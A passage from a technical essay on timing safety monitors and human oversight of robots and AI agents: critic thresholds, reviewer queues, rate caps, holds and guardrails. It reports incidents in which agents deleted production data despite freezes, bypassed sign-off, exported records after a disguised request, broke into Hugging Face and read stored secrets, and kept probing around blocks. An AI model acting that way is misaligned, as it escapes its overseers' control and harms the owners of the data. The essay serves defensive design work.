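T must also be the time to violation under the policy that stays in control while the monitor responds. Thananjeyan and colleagues train their critic on the combined behaviour of the task policy and the recovery policy, which suits their system because the recovery policy can take over within a single step. For a monitor that needs 20 steps, the critic's scores would be too low, because they are based on an immediate rescue. If the response ends with a backup manoeuvre such as braking, the designer can train the critic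 to treat leaving the recoverable set as the violation, and replace H with the delay before the backup takes control.

The 5% applies to a single check, and the risk adds up over a long job. A 500-step job has 25 stretches of 20 steps, so holding the total risk to 1% requires a δ of 0.0004 and a threshold of about 0.00014.

The bound also covers only states whose score is below the threshold, but the alarm comes at the first state above it. If the score rises gradually, the chance of a violation during the response will be close to δ. But if a person steps out from behind a shelf, the score may jump from 0.01 to 0.9 in one step, and the monitor may have no time left. The earlier check allows for such a jump only as a rare event.

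In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the critic had already given a warning when violations happened, but the recovery policy, though in control, could not prevent them. An earlier warning might have helped, or the recovery policy might have failed however early it started. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the result encouraging because the warning could instead be used to call a human supervisor. But a supervisor who needs longer than the recovery policy to intervene would need an earlier warning, and so a lower threshold.

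### Errors in the critic's score

The derivation assumes the critic's scores are correct. If they can be too low by up to e, the true chance of a violation within H steps can exceed δ by up to e/γᴴ. With γ = 0.95 and H = 20, an error of 0.01 can add 2.8 percentage points, and an error of 0.05 can add 14. The designer can subtract e from the threshold to compensate. This lowers the threshold from 0.018 to 0.008 if e is 0.01, but leaves no usable threshold if e is 0.02.

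Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps the discounted chance of failure within the threshold, but only if the critic is exact for every state and action it has experienced and its training data cover everything the agent will meet later. They also assume that any step that can lead to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes cases where small risks add up. Their experiments did not depend on these assumptions. In one, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, roughly a third as often as without the critic.

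*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) measures how well critics recognise unsafe runs in familiar conditions and after changes such as a different cable layout or new objects in view. It compares a standard critic, trained like Srinivasan and colleagues', with one that also estimates how much evidence supports its score. Two of the three tasks were simulated, and in the third a real robot arm plugged in a USB connector. The table gives the share of unsafe runs that each critic caught.

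| Task | Standard, familiar | Standard, changed | SEVI, familiar | SEVI, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a block from a stack | 77% | 61% | 92% | 73% |
| Placing a nut on a peg | 23% | 38% | 66% | 48% |
| Inserting a USB connector | 58% | 51% | 82% | 57% |

On the block task, the standard critic's false alarms also rose from 7% of safe runs to 29% after the change. On the nut task, it caught more unsafe runs in the changed conditions only because it raised more alarms overall. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unsafe and safe runs it classified correctly) was about 0.5 in both conditions, no better than guessing.

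SEVI intervenes when the predicted risk or the uncertainty is too high. During training on the USB task, it had an average of 15 unsafe events, compared with 35 for the standard critic with the same recovery policy. When SEVI's critic intervened on predicted risk alone, the average was 32, so most of the improvement came from acting on uncertainty. Each average covers only three training sessions, and Shithil and Liu say the method cannot guarantee zero violations.

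In one study, the risk thresholds for each task were chosen from 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and they ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. Such thresholds may separate failures from successes well, but they don't guarantee that the monitor has enough time to intercept a failure. If the discount were 0.95, for instance, a violation certain to happen in 17 steps would score 0.42, too low to set off an alarm at any of these thresholds.

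High accuracy in classifying runs would not by itself justify a threshold of 0.018 either, because a critic can rank risks correctly and still give scores that are half the true risk. An engineer can test the threshold in simulation by running the policy for H steps without intervention from states that score just below it, then counting the violations. If none occur in 59 independent trials, the chance of a violation in such states is below 5% with 95% confidence. For a δ of 0.0004, the same test takes about 7,500 trials. The engineer should repeat the test whenever the policy or its surroundings change, because the critic may become less accurate.

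### Predicting violations within a fixed window

A critic can instead estimate the chance of a violation within H steps directly. Let uₖ be the chance of a violation within k steps. If the current state is a violation, uₖ is 1. Otherwise, u₀ is 0 and, for k ≥ 1, uₖ is the expected value of uₖ₋₁ at the next state. A program can learn u₁ through u_H, and the threshold for u_H is δ.

The table compares this with the discounted score, again with γ = 0.95, H = 20 and δ = 0.05.

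| Situation | Discounted score | Chance within 20 steps | Alarm at a score of 0.018 | Alarm at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain violation in 20 steps | 0.36 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% chance of a violation in 20 steps | 0.036 | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 4% chance of a violation in 5 steps | 0.031 | 4% | Yes | No |
| Certain violation in 60 steps | 0.046 | 0% | Yes | No |

Both alarms catch the two cases that require action, but the discounted score also raises an alarm in the other two. A score threshold of 0.05 would avoid those alarms but miss the second case.

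Training a policy under a limit on this probability is harder than using the limit for an alarm. Wachi and colleagues write that problems with a limit on the probability of any violation are very difficult to solve directly, and that existing methods mostly approximate the limit or assume simple dynamics. The usual substitute, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, can be much too strict. A 5% chance of a violation that lasts 20 steps adds one full step to the expected number, so a limit of 0.05 would allow only a 0.25% chance of that violation. Counting only the first unsafe step, as safety critics do, removes this problem.

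Deng and colleagues use a fixed window for alarms. Their controller plans several movements ahead, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each five-step block of the plan. If any block in the window has a predicted risk above the threshold, the controller searches for a safer plan that differs as little as possible from the original. This reduced the share of runs that broke a safety limit from 21.5% to 2.3% on a simulated navigation task, and from 84.5% to 37.8% with a simulated two-jointed arm.

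In both tasks the window covers 25 steps, but the controller carries out 15 before it checks again. The first check misses a violation 26 steps away, which is only 11 steps away at the next check. An external monitor that used these alarms would therefore have to respond within 11 steps. If the monitor needed 20 steps to respond, the designer would need either more frequent checks or a window of at least 34 steps.

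Checking each block separately can also underestimate the risk over the whole window. If each of five blocks carries an independent 4% chance of a violation, none exceeds a 5% threshold, but the chance of a violation over all 25 steps is about 18%. A monitor that has to limit the risk over its full response time should combine the blocks' probabilities before comparing them with δ.

A window estimate also depends on the response time the designer trained it for. If a 40-step monitor replaces a 20-step one, a critic that has only learned the chances for up to 20 steps needs more training. A discounted critic needs only a new threshold, which falls from 0.018 to about 0.006 for γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, but its scores then have to be accurate at that lower level.

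## When the monitor is a person

A safety critic's warning can go to a human supervisor instead of a backup policy. The supervisor has to notice the alarm, understand what is happening, decide what to do and do it. A quoted reaction time often covers only noticing the alarm. The later steps can take much longer, and any of them can fail. The instructor who watched the F-16 fall noticed, understood and decided in time, but he couldn't reach the student's controls.

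### A quick reaction and a competent response

Suppose a self-driving car on a motorway asks its driver to take over because the lane ahead is closed. The driver, who has been reading, has both hands on the wheel after two seconds. By then they may not have seen the lorry beside them or worked out which lane is closing. Say they need another eight seconds before they steer as well as someone who had been driving all along. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

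At 25 m/s, the car travels 50 m in the first two seconds and 200 m in the next eight. If the designer times the request to allow only for the two-second reaction, the driver reaches the closure while still working out what is happening around them. They might brake too hard or swerve into the lorry, even though a reaction-time test would have rated them as fast.

The designer can limit the wait by having the car stop itself. If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 250 m before braking and another 78 m while stopping, so the request must come at least 328 m before the closure.

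But that distance is only enough if the driver does nothing. A driver who grabs the wheel after 9.9 seconds cancels the automatic stop due at ten seconds, and still needs eight seconds to regain proper control. If they then have to brake to a halt, the car needs about 526 m in total. The car could instead cancel the automatic stop only once the driver is steering steadily, which brings the distance back to 328 m. However, it might then brake against the wishes of a driver who has seen a lorry close behind.

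### A warning threshold for pedestrians

*BlinkBud* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype earbud with a rear-facing camera that warns pedestrians of cars and bicycles coming up behind them. A phone estimates how long each vehicle would take to hit the wearer and sounds an alarm when that time falls to about 3.3 seconds.

Li and colleagues say that 3.3 seconds matches the average human reaction time, but elsewhere in the paper they put the average reaction to a sound at 0.5 seconds. The system adds about 72 milliseconds: 30 to take and send the picture, 39 to analyse it and up to 3 to sound the alarm. Together, the human reaction and the system's delay take less than 0.6 seconds.

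The two figures are compatible if the half-second covers only noticing the sound. Suppose the pedestrian then needs one second to turn and find the car, half a second to choose a direction and one second to step aside. With the system's delay, the whole response takes just under 3.1 seconds, so an alarm at 3.3 seconds would be about right.

The camera's range is often too short for such an early alarm. On average, the system first recognises a car at 12 m and a bicycle or motorcycle at 6 m. From those distances, a car at 30 km/h reaches a standing pedestrian in 1.4 seconds and a cyclist at 20 km/h does so in 1.1 seconds. After the system's delay and the half-second reaction, the pedestrian has about 0.9 seconds to avoid the car or 0.5 seconds to avoid the cyclist. A 12 m range gives 3.3 seconds of warning only if the car approaches at about 13 km/h or slower.

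Li and colleagues consider the range sufficient because a car at 30 km/h travels only 4.1 m in half a second. This comparison allows no time for the pedestrian to move. Their figure of 72 milliseconds also excludes the wait for the next picture, and the earbud takes pictures only intermittently to save power.

Better range would allow earlier alarms but cause more false ones, because drivers often steer around a pedestrian only when they get close. In tests on video from a university campus, the system wrongly reported danger in 4.9% of its risk assessments and missed a danger in 1.5%. If the phone assessed the risk once a second, that would mean about three mistaken warnings a minute, though consecutive mistakes might sound like a single alarm. In a separate trial, 43 volunteers used the system for a day and gave its speed a median rating of 4 out of 5. The trial relied on questionnaires,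 so it doesn't show whether anyone would have moved out of the way in time.

### Review queues

When one person watches many systems, an alarm may have to wait while they deal with others. Suppose flags arrive at random times, λ per hour on average, and a single reviewer can clear μ per hour. In the simplest queueing model, the length of each review is random too, and the mean number of hours from flag to clearance is

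1 / (μ − λ)

The table shows the results for a reviewer who can clear ten cases an hour.

| Flags per hour | Mean time to clearance | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 30 hours |

The review takes six minutes on average in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. The 95th percentile is always about three times the mean. At ten flags an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

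Suppose a faulty program corrupts up to 100 customer records an hour until a reviewer stops it, and the company can restore at most 1,000. If the engineer uses the 95th percentile for H, the alarm must sound by the 850th corrupted record at eight flags an hour, and by the 400th at 9.5 flags an hour. At 9.9, the program could corrupt 3,000 records before the reviewer stopped it, so no threshold works. Even with a workable threshold, the reviewer will take longer than the engineer allowed in one case in 20.

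Lowering the threshold from 850 to 400 to allow for a slow reviewer will usually produce more flags, which lengthen the queue and delay reviews further. If the number of flags rises from 9.5 to 9.9 an hour, the added delay makes even 400 far too high. An engineer therefore has to choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together, and can estimate the load by counting the flags each threshold would have raised on past data.

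At 9.5 flags an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the same queue cuts the average delay from two hours to under eight minutes. More uniform review times also help. If every review took exactly six minutes, a single reviewer's average delay would fall to 63 minutes.

Urgent cases can also go to the front of the queue. If one of the 9.5 flags that arrive each hour is urgent, the reviewer clears it in about 12 minutes on average, while the others take about 13 minutes longer than before. This relies on sorting the flags correctly, because a serious case labeled as ordinary waits with the rest.

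In the model, flags arrive independently, but a single incident can raise many at once. A reviewer who normally gets eight flags an hour has time for only two more, so a burst of 100 takes 50 working hours to clear. A flag that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours for a reviewer who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the system can't wait that long, it needs a reviewer on call or a rule that stops it when nobody answers.

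### Flags and reviews at AI companies

Companies that build advanced AI now face this problem with their own software agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50.

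The flag count comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that flagged transcripts first go through further automated review, and that the 50 that people review are the highest-priority cases. The reviewers therefore don't have 100,000 cases waiting each week. But a person sees only about one flag in 2,000, so almost every decision to dismiss a flag depends on the automated review.

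Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one to two transcripts per thousand are flagged. Pistillo and colleagues infer that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which means people review at most about one in a million. They estimate that OpenAI's monitoring escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions for review. The companies may define a transcript and an escalation differently, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's oversight is stricter.

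Anthropic also screens every agent action before it runs. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that this screening blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August 2026. The screening can block an action without waiting for a person, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that such monitors generally stop only the individual action, so the agent can keep looking for a way around the block until somebody intervenes.

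One proposal is that companies report their *time-to-review-and-patch*. This is the time from the agent's action until staff have dealt with the problem, including the time to raise an automated flag and the time for a person to review it. H is similar, but ends as soon as someone has stopped the agent, even if the repair takes longer.

In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. The response therefore took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, nearly 90% of it after the review began. More reviewers could have saved at most three minutes. A reviewer with the authority to pause the run might have saved far more, though OpenAI's timings don't show why ending the run took 2.5 hours.

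Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published documents that reviewers should either dismiss a flag quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. An engineer who had relied on that 30-minute limit would have underestimated the length of the last stage by two hours.

Human reviewers at Anthropic reportedly almost always finish their reviews within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That may be soon enough to uncover slow sabotage of a research project, but a harm that takes minutes will be over before the review begins.

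Pistillo and colleagues also ask what would happen if a single incident raised 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, the rate Anthropic reports, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks. Fifty is not the most Anthropic's staff could manage, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency. But reviewers would have to work 100 times as fast to finish in a week. The calculation also leaves out the flags that would keep arriving from elsewhere, which would add to the backlog.

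Reviewers may not need to read all 5,000 flags before they act. If one flag in ten is genuine and they pick at random, they will find the first genuine one after ten reviews on average, or about a day and a half at 50 a week. If only one in 100 is genuine, it takes two weeks. The reviewer who finds it could then pause every agent involved and leave the remaining flags for later. H would then depend on how quickly reviewers find the first genuine flag and whether they can pause the whole group.

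### How oversight wears down the overseer

These calculations assume that a reviewer works as carefully on the thousandth case as on the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, usually for something harmless, the person stops paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, the person also loses track of what it is doing and why, and is poorly prepared to step in suddenly. Over months or years, they may also lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less ready to take over from a failing system as it does more by itself.

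Agents produce plans, tool commands, explanations and messages to other agents faster than a person can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

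The evidence that a reviewer's performance declines over time is less direct. It includes research on skills lost after long use of automation, developers' accounts of becoming detached from their code, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from reviewing safety alarms. This research makes a decline plausible, but an engineer can't use it to estimate how many more problems a reviewer will miss after four hours or after a year.

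Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial that is closer to the reviewer's task. AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. This suggests that a person's approval may add little independent judgement, although the size of the effect depends on how often people would have chosen the same option unaided.

Careless reviews can make the response time look better. At 9.5 flags an hour, reducing the time a reviewer spends on each case from six minutes to three shortens the mean time to clearance from two hours to under six minutes. But if the reviewer then dismisses 40% of the real problems instead of 10%, four times as many get through.

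Wrongly dismissing an alarm has the same effect as responding too late, so it also lowers the system's constraint limit. For the cleaning robot with a 20-step response, the limit could be 2.3 if the monitor failed on 1% of alarms. If a person dismisses 10% of genuine alarms, the limit drops to 0.23, and at 40% to about 0.06.

Engineers therefore have to measure what reviewers miss as well as how long they take. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security staff in the US already see fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process test samples whose results they don't know in advance. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review agents at AI companies. They also caution that reviewers who suspect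 a test may be more careful than usual, which would make the results too favourable.

Planted cases can also give reviewers something to find. Suppose one flag in 1,000 is genuine and a reviewer handles 64 flags a day. A genuine problem then comes up about once every three weeks. One planted case for every 50 ordinary flags would add more than one a day. If the reviewer caught the first 59 planted cases, the engineer could say with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of such cases. That would take about nine weeks, and the result would apply only to problems that resemble the planted ones.

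Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points, so that people think before they approve. They also call for displays that help an overseer follow what an agent is doing, or catch up after losing track. Employers should train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades, and give them enough hands-on work to keep their skills.

Most of these remedies take up reviewers' time. If breaks and practice use 5% of the working day, a reviewer who could clear ten cases an hour now clears 9.5. At eight flags an hour, the mean time to clearance rises from 30 minutes to 40. At 9.5 flags an hour, the queue never stops growing, so the employer has to add reviewers or reduce the number of flags before scheduling breaks and practice.

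## Caps and holds for software agents

When reviewers can't respond any faster, an engineer can slow the agent down by setting limits in the systems it uses. A database can cap deletions at 50 a minute, a payment service can cap total purchases per day, and a server can limit the agent to ten running copies. These caps set the rate bound, so the engineer doesn't have to estimate it.

Money spent, records changed, requests sent and copies running are suitable quantities to monitor because each normally rises in small steps. A password leak has no gradual increase to monitor, since the first disclosure may do all the harm.

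### Choosing a rate cap

Suppose an agent that tidies a customer database can delete 200 records a minute, and the person who monitors it needs 15 minutes to stop it. The agent can delete 3,000 records in that time. If the company can tolerate losing only 1,000, even an alarm at the first deletion comes too late. The company has to cap the rate at about 66 a minute or shorten the response to five minutes. Either change is only just enough, because the agent can still delete about 1,000 records during the response.

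| Highest rate (records per minute) | Latest alarm, 15-minute response | Latest alarm, five-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | None works | At the first deletion |
| 66 | 10 records | 670 records |
| 50 | 250 records | 750 records |
| 20 | 700 records | 900 records |

An agent that deletes 50 records a minute can delete 750 during a 15-minute response, so the alarm must come by the 250th deletion to keep the total within 1,000. If ordinary jobs delete up to 200 records, an alarm at 250 won't interrupt them. At 60 records a minute, the alarm would have to come by the 100th deletion and would interrupt many ordinary jobs.

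The alarm threshold also depends on how the database counts a minute. If its counter resets on the clock minute, a 15-minute response can overlap 16 counting periods, so the agent could delete 800 records in that time. The alarm would then have to come by the 200th deletion. Capping deletions over any 60 consecutive seconds avoids this.

The database itself has to enforce the cap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The paper points out that a prohibition in a prompt is one request among others and doesn't prevent the action.

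A cap on the total works even if nobody answers the alarm. If the database refuses every deletion after the 1,000th, the loss stays within the limit however long the response takes. But a legitimate job with 5,000 deletions stops four times, and someone has to renew the cap each time. If that person renews it without checking, a harmful job can make 5,000 deletions too.

An engineer setting a spending cap has to allow for billing delays. Suppose an agent can spend up to $2 a minute on cloud computing, and the provider updates the bill once an hour. Up to $120 may be missing from the latest figure, so to keep spending within $500 the agent has to stop when the bill shows $380.

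### Several agents under one cap

Ten agents that can each delete 50 records a minute can delete 7,500 in 15 minutes. To keep the total at 50 a minute, the company can allow each agent five deletions a minute or let all ten share an allowance of 50. A shared allowance wastes less because busy agents can use what idle agents don't.

The alarm also has to count the total across all ten agents. If each agent had its own alarm at 250 records, all ten could reach 249 without setting one off, and 2,490 records would be gone.

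Even a shared counter can fail if agents check it and act in separate steps. Suppose it is at 950 and each of the ten agents tries to delete 50 records. If all ten check the counter before any of them deletes, each finds room for 50 more, and together they take the total to 1,450. The database therefore has to check the counter and reserve the 50 in one step.

The response isn't complete until every agent has stopped. Suppose a reviewer stops the first of ten agents after 15 minutes and then needs another minute for each of the rest. At five deletions a minute each, the other nine delete 225 more records, which lowers the highest safe alarm threshold from 250 deletions to 25. If the agents share an allowance, those still running can use the stopped agents' share and delete up to 450 records instead of 225, so no threshold works. A single switch that blocks deletions for the whole group solves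 both problems.

Agents from different organisations may use the same database, and no single operator can stop them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between such agents can cause failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. In this example, the database owner is best placed to enforce a common cap.

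### Irreversible actions and holds

A rate cap doesn't help if the first action does all the damage. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions. An alarm that goes off after $100,000 has been transferred to the wrong account comes too late, as it would after the deletion of PocketOS's database.

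A *hold* restores the margin by delaying an action after an agent requests it. If a reviewer needs up to 15 minutes to assess and cancel a transfer, a 20-minute hold leaves five minutes to spare. The hold can be shorter if the harm comes some time after execution. For example, if the bank lets customers recall a transfer for ten minutes after it executes, a five-minute hold is just long enough for the 15-minute response.

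The engineer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds before the hold ends. If the action then goes ahead, the hold must last as long as the slowest review. With the review queue described earlier, at eight flags an hour, a 90-minute hold would let about one request in 20 through before its review was finished. If the system refuses the action, a slow review delays the work but doesn't let an unreviewed action through.

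Conditions can change during a hold. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, and a colleague saves new work there before the reviewer approves. The system should delete only the files the reviewer saw, or require a new approval.

A hold is also useless if the agent has the authority to lift it. Wang and colleagues describe a case in December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and one of Amazon's cloud services was offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

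For deletions, the hold can come after the agent has finished. The system moves the files to a recycle bin and destroys them 24 hours later, so the agent can carry on while the reviewer has time to restore them. This works only if every deletion goes through the bin. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which Google's Antigravity agent was meant to clear one project's cache but wiped a whole drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

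### Incidents with no time to intervene

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, counting some incidents under more than one. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. The agent was working with high autonomy in 54 of those 60, meaning people only delegated the task, approved its proposals or watched. In the other six, a person took part at each step.

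The 54 cases make up 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents, and the six make up 1% of the other 453. These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in practice, because the databases contain only incidents that became public. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

Some actions were too fast for a monitor to intercept, such as the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database. In other cases, the system had no checkpoint. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left, so a monitor reading the log could not have prevented it. A hold on any export of more than 100 records, for instance, would have given a reviewer time to question the request.

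In another 42 incidents, people tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, but failed. For example, an AI alignment director at Meta saw an agent start deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

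### Comparing checks, rollback and caps

The three kinds of control give the monitor different deadlines.

| Control | When the response must be complete | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check or hold before execution | Before the action runs | The check passes a harmful action | Delay to each checked action |
| Check afterwards, with rollback | Before the harm spreads or the saved version expires | Other people have already seen or used the result | Storage, and loss of later work |
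| Rate cap | Before the total reaches the harm limit | One action within the cap does serious harm | Slower work |
| Cap on the total | No deadline | Harm occurs below the cap | Legitimate jobs stop partway |

Checking every action before it runs can be slow. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a check took about 7 to 12 seconds, which would add roughly two to three hours to a 1,000-step job if each step waited for its own check.

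Rollback avoids that delay but can also undo good work. If a company backs up its database every hour and needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, restoring the last good backup can erase 75 minutes of everyone's changes. Backups also expire, so a company that keeps them for 30 days can't use them to repair a fault it finds after 40 days.

Some agent actions affect systems that the company cannot restore. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a booking service removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place.

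Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches everything. For the database agent, a hold could cover bulk exports and permanent deletions, and rollback could cover ordinary edits. A shared cap would limit the damage from anything the hold and rollback missed.

### How predictive guardrails gain lead time

Holds give a monitor more time to intervene by delaying the action, and predictive guardrails do so by recognising earlier that the agent's current course leads to harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents one such guardrail, ReGuard, which applies the idea of recoverable states to language-model agents.

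One test used a simulated shopping site where the agent had to bring a cart within a $50 budget but could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose each item costs $15. A cart of eight can still meet the budget, because removing five leaves three items, which cost $45. A cart of nine is already too large, although the overspending happens only at checkout. If the agent wastes one of its five chances to remove an item, even eight items are too many.

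ReGuard has a monitor and a recovery policy, trained together. The monitor estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible after its next action. In a simulated driving task, closeness to failure means the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. If the estimate is negative, ReGuard replaces the agent's proposed action with one from the recovery policy.

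The recovery policy, driving from start to finish, reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given instructions but no special training, succeeded in 31.7% and failed in 68.2%. In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget. The small language model underlying ReGuard kept five within budget without the extra training, but eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference.

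In a further driving experiment, Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to recognise only whether the next action would cause a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination hardly improved on the unprotected agents, because the monitor often couldn't detect danger early enough for the policy to recover.

ReGuard overestimated the chance of recovery, recognising only 56% of the proposed actions from which its recovery policy would have failed to save the car. An engineer could make it intervene while the estimate was still slightly positive, but this would cause more unnecessary interventions. Training also requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge for many kinds of agent.

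Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, forecast harmful text instead of harmful actions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, their method, BRT-Align, uses the model's internal state zₜ to estimate

V(zₜ) = min ℓ(zₖ), for k from t to T

where T is the end of the reply and ℓ is a safety margin. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the text so far is offensive. V is therefore the lowest margin in the rest of the reply.

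Suppose the probabilities after four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3. A monitor triggered by a negative margin raises the alarm at the fourth token, but V is already −0.3 at the first, so a perfect forecast of V would allow the alarm three tokens earlier. Karnik and Bansal make forecasting easier by having the model always choose its most likely next token. With some randomness in that choice, the same state could lead to either a safe or an unsafe reply.

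In tests on five open models, the version of BRT-Align trained on the whole course of each reply gave an average warning of seven to ten tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that is 0.14 to 0.2 seconds, which may be enough for a program to stop the reply but not for a person. A hold that always keeps the latest 50 tokens hidden from the user gives the monitor another second.

The earlier-warning version recognised 98.5% of unsafe replies and 75.0% of safe ones from Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On one set of test prompts, 14% of the model's replies were unsafe. At those rates, 1,000 replies would produce 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones. A second version, trained only on how each reply ended, would produce 135 correct alarms and 138 false ones, but its first correct warning came at about the 13th token on average, compared with the tenth for the earlier-warning version.

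BRT-Align can also steer a reply by making small changes to the model's internal state. The earlier-warning version produced safe replies to between 54% and 85% of the prompts that otherwise led to unsafe ones, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal measured safety only with a classifier for offensive language, so these results don't show whether the method could predict a harmful deletion or payment.

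### Timelines of two breaches in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The dates and times in the table come from OpenAI's incident report.

| Date (UTC) | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Earlier alert | Staff link unusual activity to a test but advise that it need not stop |
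| July 5 | Earlier alert | Staff find that agents control an internal server and take it offline; tests resume on July 7 |
| July 8, 00:06 | Onset | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Harm to Hugging Face | Agents compromise parts of its production systems |
| July 19, 12:03 | Detection | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| July 19, 17:37 | Containment begins | Staff start stopping the test runs |
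| July 20 | Attribution | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | Containment continues | OpenAI shuts down the remaining work with the main model family involved |

Almost 11.5 days passed between the agents' first contact with the internet and the alert on July 19. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The alert was about new activity inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

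Hugging Face had ended the attack by then. It did so two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation similarly said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing who was behind the attack, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source.

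The response on July 19 was too slow to prevent at least one further harm. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the runs almost three hours later. An automatic pause at the alert might have kept the agents from reading the secrets.

The June 27 alert came 11 days before the agents reached the internet on July 8, but staff decided to let the test continue, so a lower alarm threshold wouldn't have helped. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It plans to define which behaviours require escalation and who may pause a run.

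The second breach began before the first but became known later. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's account.

| Date | Stage | Event |
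|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Onset | The agent gains access to the portal |
| Mid-August | Detection and attribution by OpenAI | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier runs |
| September 10 | Notification | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| September 11 | Detection by the agency | Staff read the email |
| September 15 | Government response | The agency informs Australia's cyber security authority |
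| September 22 | Government response | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | Investigation | The government announces the breach and says investigations continue |

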